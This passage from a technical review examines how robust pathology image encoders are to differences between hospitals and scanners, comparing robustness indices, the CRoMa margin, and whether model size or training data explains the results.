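With 6 SO neighbours and 2 OS neighbours, the index is 6/8 = 0.75. In practice, researchers add up the counts over all tiles before dividing. An index of 1 means that which informative neighbours are close depends only on disease, 0 means that it depends only on the hospital, and 0.5 means that SO and OS neighbours are equally common.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced an earlier version of the index in January 2025. They took 2,000 tiles from TCGA, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres, and computed embeddings with ten pathology encoders. For each tile's 50 nearest neighbours, they counted how many shared its cancer type and divided by how many came from its centre. Neighbours that share both (SS) count above and below the line:

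R = (SS + SO) / (SS + OS).

This ratio has no upper limit. If the 50 neighbours consist of 40 SS, 6 SO, 2 OS and 2 that share neither property, the old index is 46/42, or about 1.10, and the current one is 0.75. When SO equals OS, the old index is 1 and the current one is 0.5. A score of 0.93 is therefore slightly below this break-even point on the old index but excellent on the current one.

Only Virchow2, with an index of 1.2, scored above 1. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and UNI 0.88, so the larger encoder did better in that family. In the Phikon family the larger encoder did worse, with 0.74 for Phikon-v2 and 0.84 for Phikon. A linear classifier could identify the medical centre from the embeddings of all ten encoders, including Virchow2, with at least 93% accuracy.

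### PathoROB

De Jong and Teuwen then worked with a larger team to build PathoROB, a benchmark that uses the current definition of RI. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues used it to test 20 encoders on images covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), the centres differ in surgical technique, scanners, staining and laboratory protocol. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, dates the journal version of the PathoROB paper, in *Nature Communications*, to 11 June 2026.

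Kömen and colleagues found robustness deficits in all 20 encoders. Ebbert and Della Corte report that the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and correlated at 0.69 with the amount of training data. This correlation alone can't show how much of the improvement came from data and how much from model size.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports the index for several encoders, averaged over three PathoROB datasets. Virchow2 (0.861) and Virchow (0.815), both with 632 million parameters, scored highest. H-optimus-0 (0.800) and Midnight-12k (0.759), with 1.1 billion parameters each, and UNI2-h (0.757), with 681 million, followed. Phikon-v2, with 307 million, scored only 0.470, but fine-tuning raised its score to 0.836 without enlarging the encoder.

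An average over datasets is hard to interpret because the score expected by chance differs between datasets. An encoder that places tiles at random would score 0.5 on a dataset with two tissue classes and two hospitals in equal numbers, because SO and OS neighbours would be equally likely. PathoROB's dataset of oesophageal tissue has six classes and three sources, so a random neighbour is SO with probability 1/6 × 2/3 = 1/9 and OS with probability 5/6 × 1/3 = 5/18. This gives an index of about 0.29, so a score of 0.5 on that dataset is well above chance.

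### Tiles that drop out of the index

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), of Radboud University Medical Center, raised a more serious problem in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. They focused on PathoROB's Camelyon dataset, which has 20,400 tiles of tumour and normal lymph node tissue from two hospitals. One hospital's tiles are markedly more purple than the other's. Few encoders are known to have been trained on Camelyon, whereas many have been trained on TCGA.

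The index requires a choice of how many neighbours to count. PathoROB first finds, for each encoder, the number of neighbours whose majority vote best identifies the tissue. It then uses the median of these numbers for every encoder, so a model's score can depend on which other models are in the comparison. On Camelyon the median was 11. But tiles with the same tissue from the same hospital cluster together and make up 86 to 93% of the neighbourhoods chosen this way. The first informative neighbour typically appears at about rank 149.

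Most tiles therefore have no SO or OS neighbour among their nearest 11 and contribute nothing to the index. The share that contributes ranges from about 10% for UNI to 46% for CONCHv1.5. The contributing tiles also differ between encoders, so two models' scores may be based on different parts of the dataset. The problem is much smaller on PathoROB's other datasets, where the neighbourhoods are larger. At least 67% of tiles contribute on the oesophageal dataset and at least 99% on a TCGA dataset with four cancer types from four centres.

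Grisi and colleagues propose a measure called the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa). For each tile, software finds the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours, however far away they are. With dSO and dOS as the average cosine distances to the two groups, the margin is

CRoMa = (dOS − dSO) / (dOS + dSO).

If the OS neighbours are 0.30 away on average and the SO neighbours 0.20, the margin is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. A positive margin means the same tissue from another hospital is closer than different tissue from the same hospital. Doubling both distances leaves the margin unchanged, so an encoder can't score better by placing all its tiles close together, as it can with plain cosine distance.

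Every tile receives a margin, so all encoders are compared on the same 20,400 tiles. Ranking the encoders by median margin still gives almost the same order as ranking them by RI, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on Camelyon. The flaw in RI therefore affects the size of particular gaps more than the overall order. For example, UNI2-h has an RI of 0.515 and Prov-GigaPath only 0.375, but their median margins are 0.04 and 0.01.

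### Margins and parameter counts

The table lists the 20 pathology encoders by size, with results on Camelyon. "Hospital-dominated" tiles have a margin of zero or less. The last row is a control, a general-purpose encoder trained on everyday images. The parameter counts are from Grisi and colleagues. They list CONCH at 86 million, while *DaX* lists it at 90 million.

| Encoder | Parameters | Pretraining | Median margin | Hospital-dominated tiles | Tiles that enter RI |
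|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost40M | 22 million | images alone | −0.32 | 92.2% | 27.2% |
| CONCH | 86 million | images and text | 0.20 | 22.5% | 35.9% |
| H0-mini | 86 million | distilled | 0.17 | 18.0% | 38.7% |
| Hibou-B | 86 million | images alone | −0.09 | 73.7% | 13.4% |
| Phikon | 86 million | images alone | −0.20 | 90.5% | 16.6% |
| CONCHv1.5 | 307 million | images and text | 0.19 | 17.4% | 46.3% |
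| MUSK | 307 million | images and text | 0.04 | 40.3% | 28.0% |
| mSTAR | 307 million | distilled | 0.02 | 41.8% | 18.0% |
| UNI | 307 million | images alone | −0.03 | 65.1% | 9.6% |
| GPFM | 307 million | distilled | −0.10 | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Phikon-v2 | 307 million | images alone | −0.21 | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| Hibou-L | 307 million | images alone | −0.44 | 99.3% | 12.1% |
| Virchow2 | 632 million | images alone | 0.20 | 12.9% | 31.4% |
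| Virchow | 632 million | images alone | 0.16 | 22.1% | 26.4% |
| UNI2-h | 681 million | images alone | 0.04 | 37.0% | 13.0% |
| Midnight-12k | 1.1 billion | images alone | 0.11 | 35.4% | 19.8% |
| H-optimus-1 | 1.1 billion | images alone | 0.08 | 21.9% | 17.2% |
| H-optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | images alone | 0.05 | 31.5% | 23.7% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1.1 billion | images alone | 0.01 | 47.0% | 14.4% |
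| GenBio-PathFM | 1.13 billion | images alone | 0.19 | 9.2% | 38.3% |
| *DINOv2-B (control)* | 86 million | everyday images | 0.05 | 34.5% | 68.0% |

Across the 20 pathology encoders, the rank correlation between parameter count and median margin is about 0.36. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to strongly positive. CONCH, one of the smallest encoders, ties with Virchow2 for the highest median margin.

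The pattern is clearer among encoders trained on images alone. All six with 307 million parameters or fewer have a negative median margin, and all eight with more than 600 million have a positive one. The other two datasets show much the same pattern. On the TCGA dataset, no larger encoder in this group has a lower median than a smaller one, although a few tie. On the oesophageal dataset, every larger encoder except Prov-GigaPath has a higher median than all the smaller ones. Prov-GigaPath's median is 0.13, below the 0.17 of both UNI and Phikon.

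This is some of the best evidence from released models that size helps up to about 600 million parameters. The number of pretraining slides can't easily explain the split, because both Hibou encoders were trained on more than a million slides and have negative medians, while Midnight-12k was trained on 12,000 and has a positive one. But the two groups also differ in developers, training methods and the sources of their slides. There is no sign of a further gain above 1 billion parameters, where the five encoders have medians from 0.01 to 0.19, compared with 0.04 to 0.20 for the three between 600 and 700 million.

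In the attack test by Marza and colleagues, an encoder listed as Midnight lost only 2.7 more F1 points than Virchow2. If that was Midnight-12k, which is large by these parameter counts, then one large encoder withstood the attack nearly as well as the best mid-sized ones, and size is less likely to explain why the H-optimus models did poorly in that test.

DINOv2-B, the control, has a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders. Pretraining on tissue can evidently make an encoder better at telling two hospitals apart, since the training images contain the marks of each laboratory. But DINOv2-B is worse than the pathology encoders at recognising tissue, so a positive margin does not make an encoder useful. With nearest-neighbour voting, DINOv2-B classified tiles as tumour or normal with 91.9% balanced accuracy, against 92.6 to 98.8% for the pathology encoders. On the harder TCGA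 task, with four cancer types, DINOv2-B reached 60.7% and the best pathology encoder 88.2%.

### Two sizes from the same family

Four families in the table include encoders of different sizes. The next table gives the median margins of the smaller and then the larger encoder in each pair.

| Pair | Parameters | Camelyon | TCGA | Oesophagus | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibou-B, Hibou-L | 86 and 307 million | −0.09, −0.44 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.13, 0.11 | 512 million tiles became 1.2 billion |
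| Phikon, Phikon-v2 | 86 and 307 million | −0.20, −0.21 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.17, 0.12 | 6,000 slides became about 58,000, from more sources; new training method |
| CONCH, CONCHv1.5 | 86 and 307 million | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.44, 0.39 | CONCHv1.5 started from UNI, with more slides behind it |
| UNI, UNI2-h | 307 and 681 million | −0.03, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.07 | 0.17, 0.22 | 100,000 slides became over 350,000; longer embeddings |

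The Hibou pair comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same developer trained both encoders with DINOv2 on more than a million of its own slides. The larger encoder, Hibou-L, did far worse on Camelyon. For a typical tile, it placed more than 9,000 other tiles closer than the nearest tile of the same tissue from the other hospital. Yet the two encoders recognised tumour about equally well, with 97% balanced accuracy, and their margins on the other datasets are nearly the same. Camelyon has only two hospitals, so Hibou-L may just be very sensitive to the difference between their stains. Hibou-L was more robust than the smaller encoder in the attack test by Marza and colleagues, so a larger encoder can do better on one measure of robustness and worse on another.

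For Phikon, more parameters and nearly ten times as many slides brought no improvement on any of the three datasets. UNI2-h did better than UNI on all three, and it is the only model in the four pairs with more than 307 million parameters. Increasing model size may therefore help between about 300 and 600 million parameters, but only this pair covers that range, and the training data also changed between UNI and UNI2-h.

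CONCHv1.5 has the same number of parameters as UNI. It started from UNI's weights and was trained further on 1.26 million image-caption pairs. The median margin on Camelyon is −0.03 for UNI and 0.19 for CONCHv1.5. The difference between these two models of equal size is larger than the difference in three of the four pairs above.

*Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026) reports the robustness index for a family of models. The largest, Atlas 2, has 2 billion parameters, and the team distilled it into Atlas 2-B (86 million) and Atlas 2-S (22 million).

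| Test | Atlas 2-S (22 million) | Atlas 2-B (86 million) | Atlas 2 (2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RI, Camelyon | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.940 |
| RI, TCGA | 0.803 | 0.832 | 0.879 |
| RI, oesophagus | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| Agreement across scanners and stains | 67.7 | 67.4 | 64.5 |

On Camelyon and TCGA, the index rises with each increase in model size. On the oesophageal dataset, the three models are almost equal. The last row comes from a separate benchmark, Plismbench, which tests whether embeddings of the same tissue agree when the scanner or stain changes. The largest model did slightly worse on it. The two smaller models are distilled, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. There is also no Atlas 2 model between 86 million and 2 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether the gain stops at mid-sized models. The figures come from the models' developers, five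 of whom also co-authored PathoROB.

Alber and colleagues also tested another team's ViT-S and ViT-B from *Towards Large-Scale Training of Pathology Foundation Models*, both with 8-pixel patches. The smaller encoder had the higher index on Camelyon (0.265 against 0.147) and the oesophageal dataset (0.918 against 0.896), while the larger one had the higher index on TCGA (0.763 against 0.740). Excluding the distilled Atlas models, the larger encoder therefore had no consistent advantage in any of the four comparisons between 22 and 86 million parameters or between 86 and 307 million.

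### From embeddings to shortcuts

De Jong and colleagues found a first sign that an encoder's information about the hospital, which could be harmless, does cause errors. A linear classifier was more likely to misclassify tiles that a nearest-neighbour vote had misclassified because of their medical centre. The researchers also doubt that this information can be cleanly removed afterwards, because hospitals treat different patients, and the directions that encode the hospital may overlap with those that encode disease.

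A simplified example shows why the distances matter. Suppose an encoder starts every tile at the same point, moves it a distance D one way or the other according to disease, and moves it a distance K along a perpendicular direction according to hospital. Suppose also that every tumour tile in the training data comes from hospital A and every healthy tile from hospital B. The two groups then differ in both directions, and the probe that separates them by the widest gap weights each direction in proportion to the distance moved.

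The probe gives a tumour tile from hospital A a score proportional to D² + K², and one from hospital B a score proportional to D² − K². If D² is 3 and K² is 2, the scores are 5 and 1, so the probe classifies both tiles as tumours, but the second only narrowly. If K² were larger than D², the tile from hospital B would get a negative score and the probe would classify it as healthy.

When the starting point is perpendicular to both directions, the cosine distance to OS neighbours is proportional to D² and the distance to SO neighbours is proportional to K². The margin is therefore (D² − K²)/(D² + K²), which is 0.20 in this example. The margin also equals the ratio between the two tumour scores. In this simplified case, a negative margin means that a fully confounded probe will misclassify tumours from the wrong hospital.

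Real embeddings are much less tidy, so Grisi and colleagues tested the link with PathoROB's own procedure. They trained linear probes on sets in which disease and hospital were increasingly associated, while the total number of tiles from each class and each hospital stayed the same. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when there is none and 1 when one property fully determines the other. With 200 invented tiles, the training sets would look like this:

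| Cramér's V | Tumour, hospital A | Tumour, hospital B | Healthy, hospital A | Healthy, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

They then tested each probe on balanced data, where the hospital does not predict the disease. They measured the drop in accuracy as a share of the probe's original accuracy above chance, averaged over the strengths of association. In a yes-or-no task, where chance is 50%, a drop from 60% to 50% is a loss of 100%, and a drop from 95% to 79% is a loss of about a third.

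Encoders with higher median margins lost less performance. On tiles from the hospitals in the training data, the rank correlation between margin and preserved performance was 0.88 for Camelyon and 0.93 for both the oesophageal dataset and TCGA. At new hospitals it was 0.64 for Camelyon, 0.77 for the oesophageal dataset and 0.85 for TCGA. The weaker correlation at new hospitals makes sense, since unfamiliar stains or patients can also make a probe fail there, independently of the shortcut.

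RI predicted these losses about as well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 at known hospitals and 0.65 to 0.84 at new ones. The margin is hardly better than RI at predicting which encoders will have the largest losses, so its main advantage is that it gives a result for each tile.

The margins also agree with the Udine results on breast cancer slides, which came from a different team and did not involve a deliberate shortcut. Among the seven encoders in both studies, those with higher Camelyon margins tended to lose less F1. The rank correlation between margin and fall in F1 was about −0.8 for unseen centres and −0.95 for unseen scanners. Seven encoders is a small sample, but the agreement makes it less likely that the margins reflect only a peculiarity of the two Camelyon hospitals.

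### Hospital-dominated samples in every encoder

An encoder with a good median margin can still have many vulnerable samples. Virchow2 and CONCH both have a median margin of 0.20 on Camelyon, but 12.9% of Virchow2's tiles are hospital-dominated, compared with 22.5% of CONCH's. Grisi and colleagues also averaged the margins of the worst tenth of each encoder's tiles. This average was negative for all 20 pathology encoders on all three datasets. On Camelyon, it ranged from −0.07 for GenBio-PathFM to −0.66 for Hibou-L.

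Some encoders of different sizes also rank differently on their worst tiles than on the median. H-optimus-1, with 1.1 billion parameters, has a much lower median than CONCH (0.08 against 0.20), but its worst tenth of tiles is less severe (−0.14 against −0.20), and about the same share of its tiles are hospital-dominated. A developer who cares most about rare failures could reasonably prefer H-optimus-1, the larger encoder, even though CONCH has the better median.

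The hospital may also dominate more when the task requires finer distinctions. Grisi and colleagues tested four encoders that produce one embedding for a whole slide on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals. When the labels were benign and cancer, one of the four, PRISM, had a positive median margin (0.26). With 3,000 biopsies and six grade groups, all four medians were negative, from −0.47 to −0.09. The set of biopsies changed along with the labels, so the finer grades may not be the only cause. But neighbouring grades look more alike than cancer and benign tissue do, so the difference between hospitals is larger by comparison. An encoder that seems robust when separating tumour from normal tissue may therefore be much less robust when grading cancer.

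## Why comparisons of released models cannot isolate size

Most of the pathology evidence so far comes from comparing encoders that different companies and hospitals built in different ways, so when one beats another, its parameter count is only one possible reason. The table lists seven of the ten encoders that Akebli and Della Mea tested, with their F1 scores on breast tissue from centres excluded from the classifiers' training. The release dates come from Thiringer and colleagues.

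| Encoder | Parameters | Slides | Source of the slides | Training method | Magnification | Released | F1, unseen centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTransPath | 28 million | 32,000 | public, including TCGA | contrastive | 20× | July 2022 | 69.8 |
| CONCH | 90 million | 21,000 | accounts differ | images, then images with text | 20× | July 2023 | 74.9 |
| Phikon-v2 | 307 million | 58,000 | public, including TCGA | DINOv2 | 20× | September 2024 | 68.5 |
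| Virchow2 | 632 million | 3.1 million | Memorial Sloan Kettering | modified DINOv2 | 5×, 10×, 20×, 40× | August 2024 | 80.0 |
| UNI2-h | 681 million | over 350,000 | Mass General Brigham | DINOv2 | 20× | January 2025 | 78.0 |
| H-optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | 500,000 | Bioptimus, private | DINOv2 | 20× | July 2024 | 77.7 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1.1 billion | 171,000 | Providence | DINOv2 | 20× | May 2024 | 73.2 |

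Virchow2 scored 10 points higher than CTransPath. It has 23 times as many parameters, but it was also trained on nearly 100 times as many slides with a different method, and its developers had two more years of research to draw on. It is the only one of the ten encoders trained at four magnifications. Akebli and Della Mea suggest that this may be linked to its robustness, but say their benchmark can't isolate the effect.

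### A false effect and a hidden one

The rank correlation between parameter count and number of training slides is about 0.66 across the ten encoders in the Udine benchmark and about 0.53 across the 20 that Grisi and colleagues tested. Larger encoders would therefore tend to score higher even if only the number of training slides affected scores.

A partial correlation estimates how much of the link between size and score remains when the number of slides is held fixed. With x for size, y for the score and z for the number of slides, it is

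r = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Across the ten encoders, F1 at unseen centres has a correlation of 0.62 with model size and 0.54 with the number of slides. The correlation with size falls to 0.41 when the number of slides is held fixed, and the correlation with slides falls to 0.22 when size is held fixed. With ten encoders, neither of these partial correlations is distinguishable from zero. The benchmark can't show whether the better encoders did well because of their size, their slides, or something else that came with both.

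Confounding can also hide a real benefit of larger size. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in training slides adds 6 points of F1, and that going from 632 million to 1.1 billion parameters adds 2. Virchow2 was trained on about 18 times as many slides as Prov-GigaPath, which would add 7.5 points. Prov-GigaPath would then score 5.5 points lower than Virchow2, even though its larger size had raised its score. The actual gap is 6.8 points.

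Something like this may have happened with the Camelyon margins, where the correlation with size across all 20 encoders is only 0.36. Six encoders learned from images with text or by distillation. None of them has more than 307 million parameters, yet three (CONCH, CONCHv1.5 and H0-mini) are among the five with the highest margins. Among the other 14, which learned from images alone, the correlation is 0.72.

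The number of slides does not explain this stronger correlation, because model size and slide count correlate at only about 0.23 within the group of 14. Something else the larger encoders share could still explain it.

### What a dozen models can show

If a study tested few models, finding no significant correlation between size and robustness is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With twelve models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.59, in either direction, to be significant at the 5% level. The next table gives the threshold for other numbers of models, with the approximate chance that a study would detect a true correlation of 0.5.

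| Number of models | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 28% |
| 12 | 0.59 | 36% |
| 14 | 0.54 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 61% |
| 30 | 0.36 | 80% |

A correlation of 0.5 between model size and robustness would be a substantial effect, but a study of twelve encoders would miss it nearly two times in three. A study would need about 30 independent models to have a good chance of finding it, and no robustness comparison so far has included that many.

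In the Udine results, F1 correlates with size at 0.62 for unseen centres and 0.66 for unseen scanners. The significance threshold for ten models is 0.65, so only the scanner result is significant, although the two correlations are nearly equal. Of the four correlations that Yajnik and colleagues found on altered images, only the highest, 0.55, would pass the threshold for 14 networks, and only just. One significant result among four datasets is little evidence that size matters, but the four results are not evidence that size has no effect.

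### The 56 points behind one p-value

For the test with held-out clusters of similar images, Yajnik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.22 between size and AUC, with a p-value of 0.096. The usual test converts a correlation r from n independent points into

t = r √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)).

Fourteen networks on four datasets give 56 points. With 56 points, a correlation of 0.22 gives t = 1.66 and p of about 0.10, while a correlation of 0.2246 gives p = 0.096. The published p-value is therefore consistent with 56 points, but only if the unrounded correlation is near the top of the range that rounds to 0.22. Excluding the ResNets would leave twelve pathology encoders and 48 points, with a p-value of 0.12 to 0.14. With 14 points, the p-value would be about 0.45.

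The 56 points are not independent. Each network appears four times with the same parameter count, and a network that does well on one tissue dataset will often do well on another. An unusually good training set could raise all four of Virchow2's points, and the test would count them as four separate pieces of evidence that encoders with 632 million parameters do well.

A standard correction divides the number of points by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of points per network and c is the correlation between scores from the same network. If c were 0.5, the 56 points would be worth about 22 independent ones, and p would be about 0.3. If each network performed identically on all four datasets, they would be worth 14. Even 14 is too high, because most of the networks belong to the same family as another network in the comparison. The twelve pathology encoders, for example, come from only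 seven families.

Treating the points as independent also makes the estimate look too precise. With 56 independent points, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value from about −0.05 to 0.46. With only 14 independent points, the range is about −0.35 to 0.67, which includes a strong benefit from size. Pooling the datasets may also have lowered the correlation. Some datasets are harder than others for every network, and unless the team removed those differences first, they add scatter unrelated to size.

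Akebli and Della Mea's significance test has a similar weakness. They ranked the ten encoders under twelve conditions (three ways of splitting the data, each with four scores) and found highly significant differences on both datasets. But the four scores come from the same predictions, so the twelve rankings partly repeat one another. The test is good evidence that the encoders differ on these slides, but much weaker evidence that they would rank in the same order on others.

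### Phikon-v2, near the top and near the bottom

A correlation between size and robustness also depends on which measure of robustness a study uses. Phikon-v2 is the clearest case.

| Measure | Study | Place of Phikon-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC on worst-case altered images | Yajnik and colleagues | among the best four of 14 |
| Loss of F1 to worst-case noise | Marza and colleagues | ninth of 11 encoders trained on images alone |
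| F1 at unseen centres and on unseen scanners | Akebli and Della Mea | last of ten on both |
| Finding the same slide on another scanner | Thiringer and colleagues | last of 14 |
| Median margin on Camelyon, TCGA and oesophagus | Grisi and colleagues | 18th, 19th and 19th of 20 |

The average AUC on altered images reflects whether a classifier can still separate tumour from normal tissue after the most harmful change. F1 at an unseen centre reflects whether a decision boundary learned from some laboratories' slides works on slides from another. An encoder passes the slide-matching test if changing the scanner moves an embedding less than the typical distance between two patients' embeddings. The margin compares embedding distances due to disease with those due to the hospital.

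An encoder can do well on the first of these measures and badly on the others. Suppose an encoder shifts each tile's embedding 3 units in either direction along one axis, depending on whether the tile shows disease, and 4 units along a perpendicular axis, depending on the hospital. Under the simplified model used earlier, its margin is (9 − 16)/(9 + 16) = −0.28. A second encoder shifts embeddings 1 unit for disease and half a unit for the hospital, so its margin is 0.60. If altering an image can push either encoder's embeddings up to 2 units towards the wrong class, the first encoder's tiles stay on the correct side of the boundary and the second encoder's tiles can cross it, even though the first encoder's embeddings depend more on the hospital.

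Nobody has tested whether Phikon-v2 works this way. In Akebli and Della Mea's plots of 418 patches per tissue class from each of four scanners, Phikon-v2's embeddings separated by scanner more clearly than Virchow2's, which loosely fits the idea. But the explanation can't account for Phikon-v2's poor result under Marza and colleagues' worst-case noise, which should resemble the pixel noise in the Warwick tests. The Marza and Warwick scores treat accuracy on clean images differently, and the tests also used different datasets and noise strengths.

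These conflicting ranks affect the claim that robustness levels off at mid-sized models, because Phikon-v2 supports a different conclusion about size in each study. In the Warwick tests, it is one of the encoders on the frontier of best performance, which helps place the start of the plateau as low as 300 million parameters. Its Camelyon margin is one of those that suggest 307 million parameters is too few.

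### Test slides that an encoder may have seen before

TCGA is a common source of both pretraining and test slides. An encoder pretrained on it may therefore be tested on slides from the same laboratories as its pretraining slides, and sometimes on the same slides. Nine of the 20 encoders that Grisi and colleagues compared had TCGA in their pretraining data.

One of them is Midnight-12k, which has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained only on TCGA. It ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on the other two datasets. Its median margin was 0.40 on TCGA and 0.58 on oesophageal tissue, compared with 0.16 and 0.44 for the next encoder on each dataset.

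To test whether overlap explained the lead, Grisi and colleagues used a larger set of oesophageal tiles, 13,800 from three sources outside TCGA and 2,500 from TCGA. For a typical tile from outside TCGA, Midnight-12k placed different tissue from the same hospital about four times as far away as the same tissue from another hospital. For the TCGA tiles, the ratio was about ten. This 2.5-fold increase was the largest for any encoder.

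But the ratio rose for every encoder, even by a factor of 1.21 for the control trained on everyday photographs. It typically rose by a factor of 1.36 for the nine encoders pretrained on TCGA and 1.26 for the other eleven, so the TCGA tiles seem somewhat easier for all of them. Phikon also learned from TCGA alone, and its ratio rose by a factor of only 1.35. Midnight-12k still led when the TCGA tiles were left out, and Grisi and colleagues conclude that overlap enlarged its advantage but did not create it.

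Even so, the overlap could distort a comparison of sizes. On the TCGA dataset, the five encoders above 1 billion parameters have an average median margin of 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the three between 600 and 700 million. The two best of the five, Midnight-12k and GenBio-PathFM, both had TCGA in their pretraining data. The other three average 0.06, so going above 1 billion parameters appears to help if those two models are included and to hurt if they are excluded.

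BEETLE, the breast cancer dataset in the Udine benchmark, includes one slide from each of 164 TCGA patients, about 15% of TCGA's breast cancer cases. These slides supply 11% of the patches, but they make up one of the five held-out centres and so count for a fifth of the average score. Akebli and Della Mea can't determine which encoders were trained on which slides, and warn that the overlap with training data may have inflated the results.

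The overlap probably did not inflate the small models' scores by much here. Lunit-DINO, Lunit-BT, CTransPath and Phikon-v2 all had TCGA slides in their pretraining data, and none has more than 307 million parameters. They still had the four lowest F1 scores, both at unseen centres and on unseen scanners. If the TCGA slides did help them, the larger encoders' lead would have been wider without the overlap.

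Such checks are impossible for many other encoders because their training data are undisclosed. GPFM is the only one of the 20 encoders reported to use Camelyon, which makes that dataset appear safer, but several developers describe their collections only in part. Bioptimus has not disclosed the training method or the number of tiles for H-optimus-1. Accounts of the training data differ even for a well-documented encoder such as CONCH. Akebli and Della Mea call the data proprietary, Thiringer and colleagues call them public at first and then mixed, and Grisi and colleagues list open-access medical articles and educational material.

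### Frozen weights, embedding length and the gap above 1 billion

All four studies kept the encoders frozen. Akebli and Della Mea name this as a limitation, as do Yajnik and colleagues. Fine-tuning could favour a larger encoder, which has more weights to adapt to the task. It could also make the larger encoder overfit, as Wu and colleagues suspected for CT models with few labelled cases. One can't predict from a ranking of frozen encoders which would happen.

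Embedding length also complicates the comparison. The Udine benchmark used the same small classifier design, with a hidden layer of 256 units, for every encoder, although the embeddings ranged from 384 to 2,048 numbers. The classifier's first layer therefore had about 98,000 weights for Lunit-DINO and 524,000 for Lunit-BT, two encoders of nearly the same size trained on the same slides. Akebli and Della Mea acknowledge that one design may not suit every embedding equally well. Studies can also use different embeddings from the same encoder. Thiringer and colleagues list H0-mini's embedding as 768 numbers long, while Grisi and colleagues list it as 1,536.

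Evidence about the largest models is especially limited. The Udine benchmark includes two encoders above 1 billion parameters, the Warwick and Stockholm studies include three each, and Grisi and colleagues include five. All these encoders have between 1.1 and 1.13 billion parameters, less than twice as many as Virchow2. If F1 rose by 2 points with every doubling in size, going from Virchow2's size to 1.1 billion parameters would add 1.6 points. That is smaller than the 4.5-point difference at unseen centres between the two encoders with 1.1 billion parameters in the Udine benchmark. Over such a small range of sizes, a slow, steady benefit from size would be hard to distinguish from a plateau.

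### When studies with different flaws agree

Despite these problems, four studies with quite different designs all found that ranking the encoders by parameter count does not rank them by robustness. The studies have different weaknesses: the Warwick score includes accuracy, the mix of tissue varied between the Udine sources, and the Stockholm slides all came from one hospital. Grisi and colleagues computed their margins without training a classifier, so a classifier's design could not affect the margins. Unrelated flaws are unlikely to have hidden a dominant effect of size in every study.

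Median margins on Camelyon range from −0.44 to 0.19 among the seven encoders with 307 million parameters, and from −0.44 to 0.20 among all 20 encoders. Other differences between these models can therefore matter at least as much as size.

However, the agreement among the four studies is not fully independent evidence, because all four tested Phikon-v2, Virchow2, UNI2-h, H-optimus-0 and Prov-GigaPath. If Prov-GigaPath is fragile because of its slides or its training, each study records another poor result for a large model, and repeating the test on new tissue doesn't remove the confounding.

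A hospital choosing among existing encoders therefore has good reason to compare test results rather than parameter counts. These studies are much less useful to a developer deciding whether to enlarge an encoder, because none of them shows how Prov-GigaPath would have performed with 300 million parameters if trained on the same slides.

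## Experiments on the amount, variety and source of training data

Yajnik and colleagues advise developers to prioritize data over parameter count, which could mean collecting more images, collecting them from more hospitals and scanners, keeping only the cleaner or more useful ones, or adding images from the hospital where the model will be used. These aims can conflict. A million more X-rays from one hospital add quantity and local detail but little variety, so evidence for one aim doesn't necessarily support the others.

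### More slides

An encoder can match the accuracy of leading models with a small fraction of their training slides. In *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data*, Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues (2025) started from DINOv2 weights learned from everyday photographs and continued training on about 12,000 TCGA slides. Their model, Midnight-12k, averaged 0.763 over 13 benchmark scores, compared with 0.766 for Virchow2, trained on 3.1 million slides, and 0.755 for H-optimus-0, trained on 500,000.

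Although the slides were few, the training run drew 384 million tiles from them. There also seems to be a lower limit on the number of slides, since performance was far worse when the team used only about 1,000. On PatchCamelyon, this smaller run scored about 0.90 after half as many training steps, compared with 0.931 for Midnight-12k and 0.881 for an encoder trained only on photographs.

In *OpenMidnight*, Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model with open code and changed one part of the recipe at a time. The table gives mean scores over pathology benchmark tasks.

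| Change | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A random quarter of the slides | 0.815 | 0.807 |
| Random starting weights instead of DINOv2's | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| ViT-B (86 million parameters) instead of 1.1 billion | 0.816 | 0.789 |
| ViT-L (307 million parameters) instead of 1.1 billion | 0.816 | 0.778 |

Removing three quarters of the slides lowered accuracy by 0.008, and nearly all of that drop came from a single breast cancer task, BreakHis. Shrinking the encoder lowered accuracy by 0.027 or 0.038. In this recipe, model size mattered more for accuracy than the number of slides, the opposite of what one would expect from the advice to put data first.

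The differences are uncertain because each comes from a single training run. The ViT-L scored lower than the ViT-B, perhaps because the team had not tuned the settings enough for each size. The runs also used code with a sign error, although correcting it later changed the average score by less than 0.002.

Grandhi and colleagues compared encoders with 307 million and 1.1 billion parameters, both trained on the same slides. They trained a new classifier for each task and measured accuracy. Because the training data was the same, this comparison could help show whether robustness levels off at mid-sized models, but they did not run the other test this would require, at a hospital that supplied no training data.

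### Twice the slides at the same size

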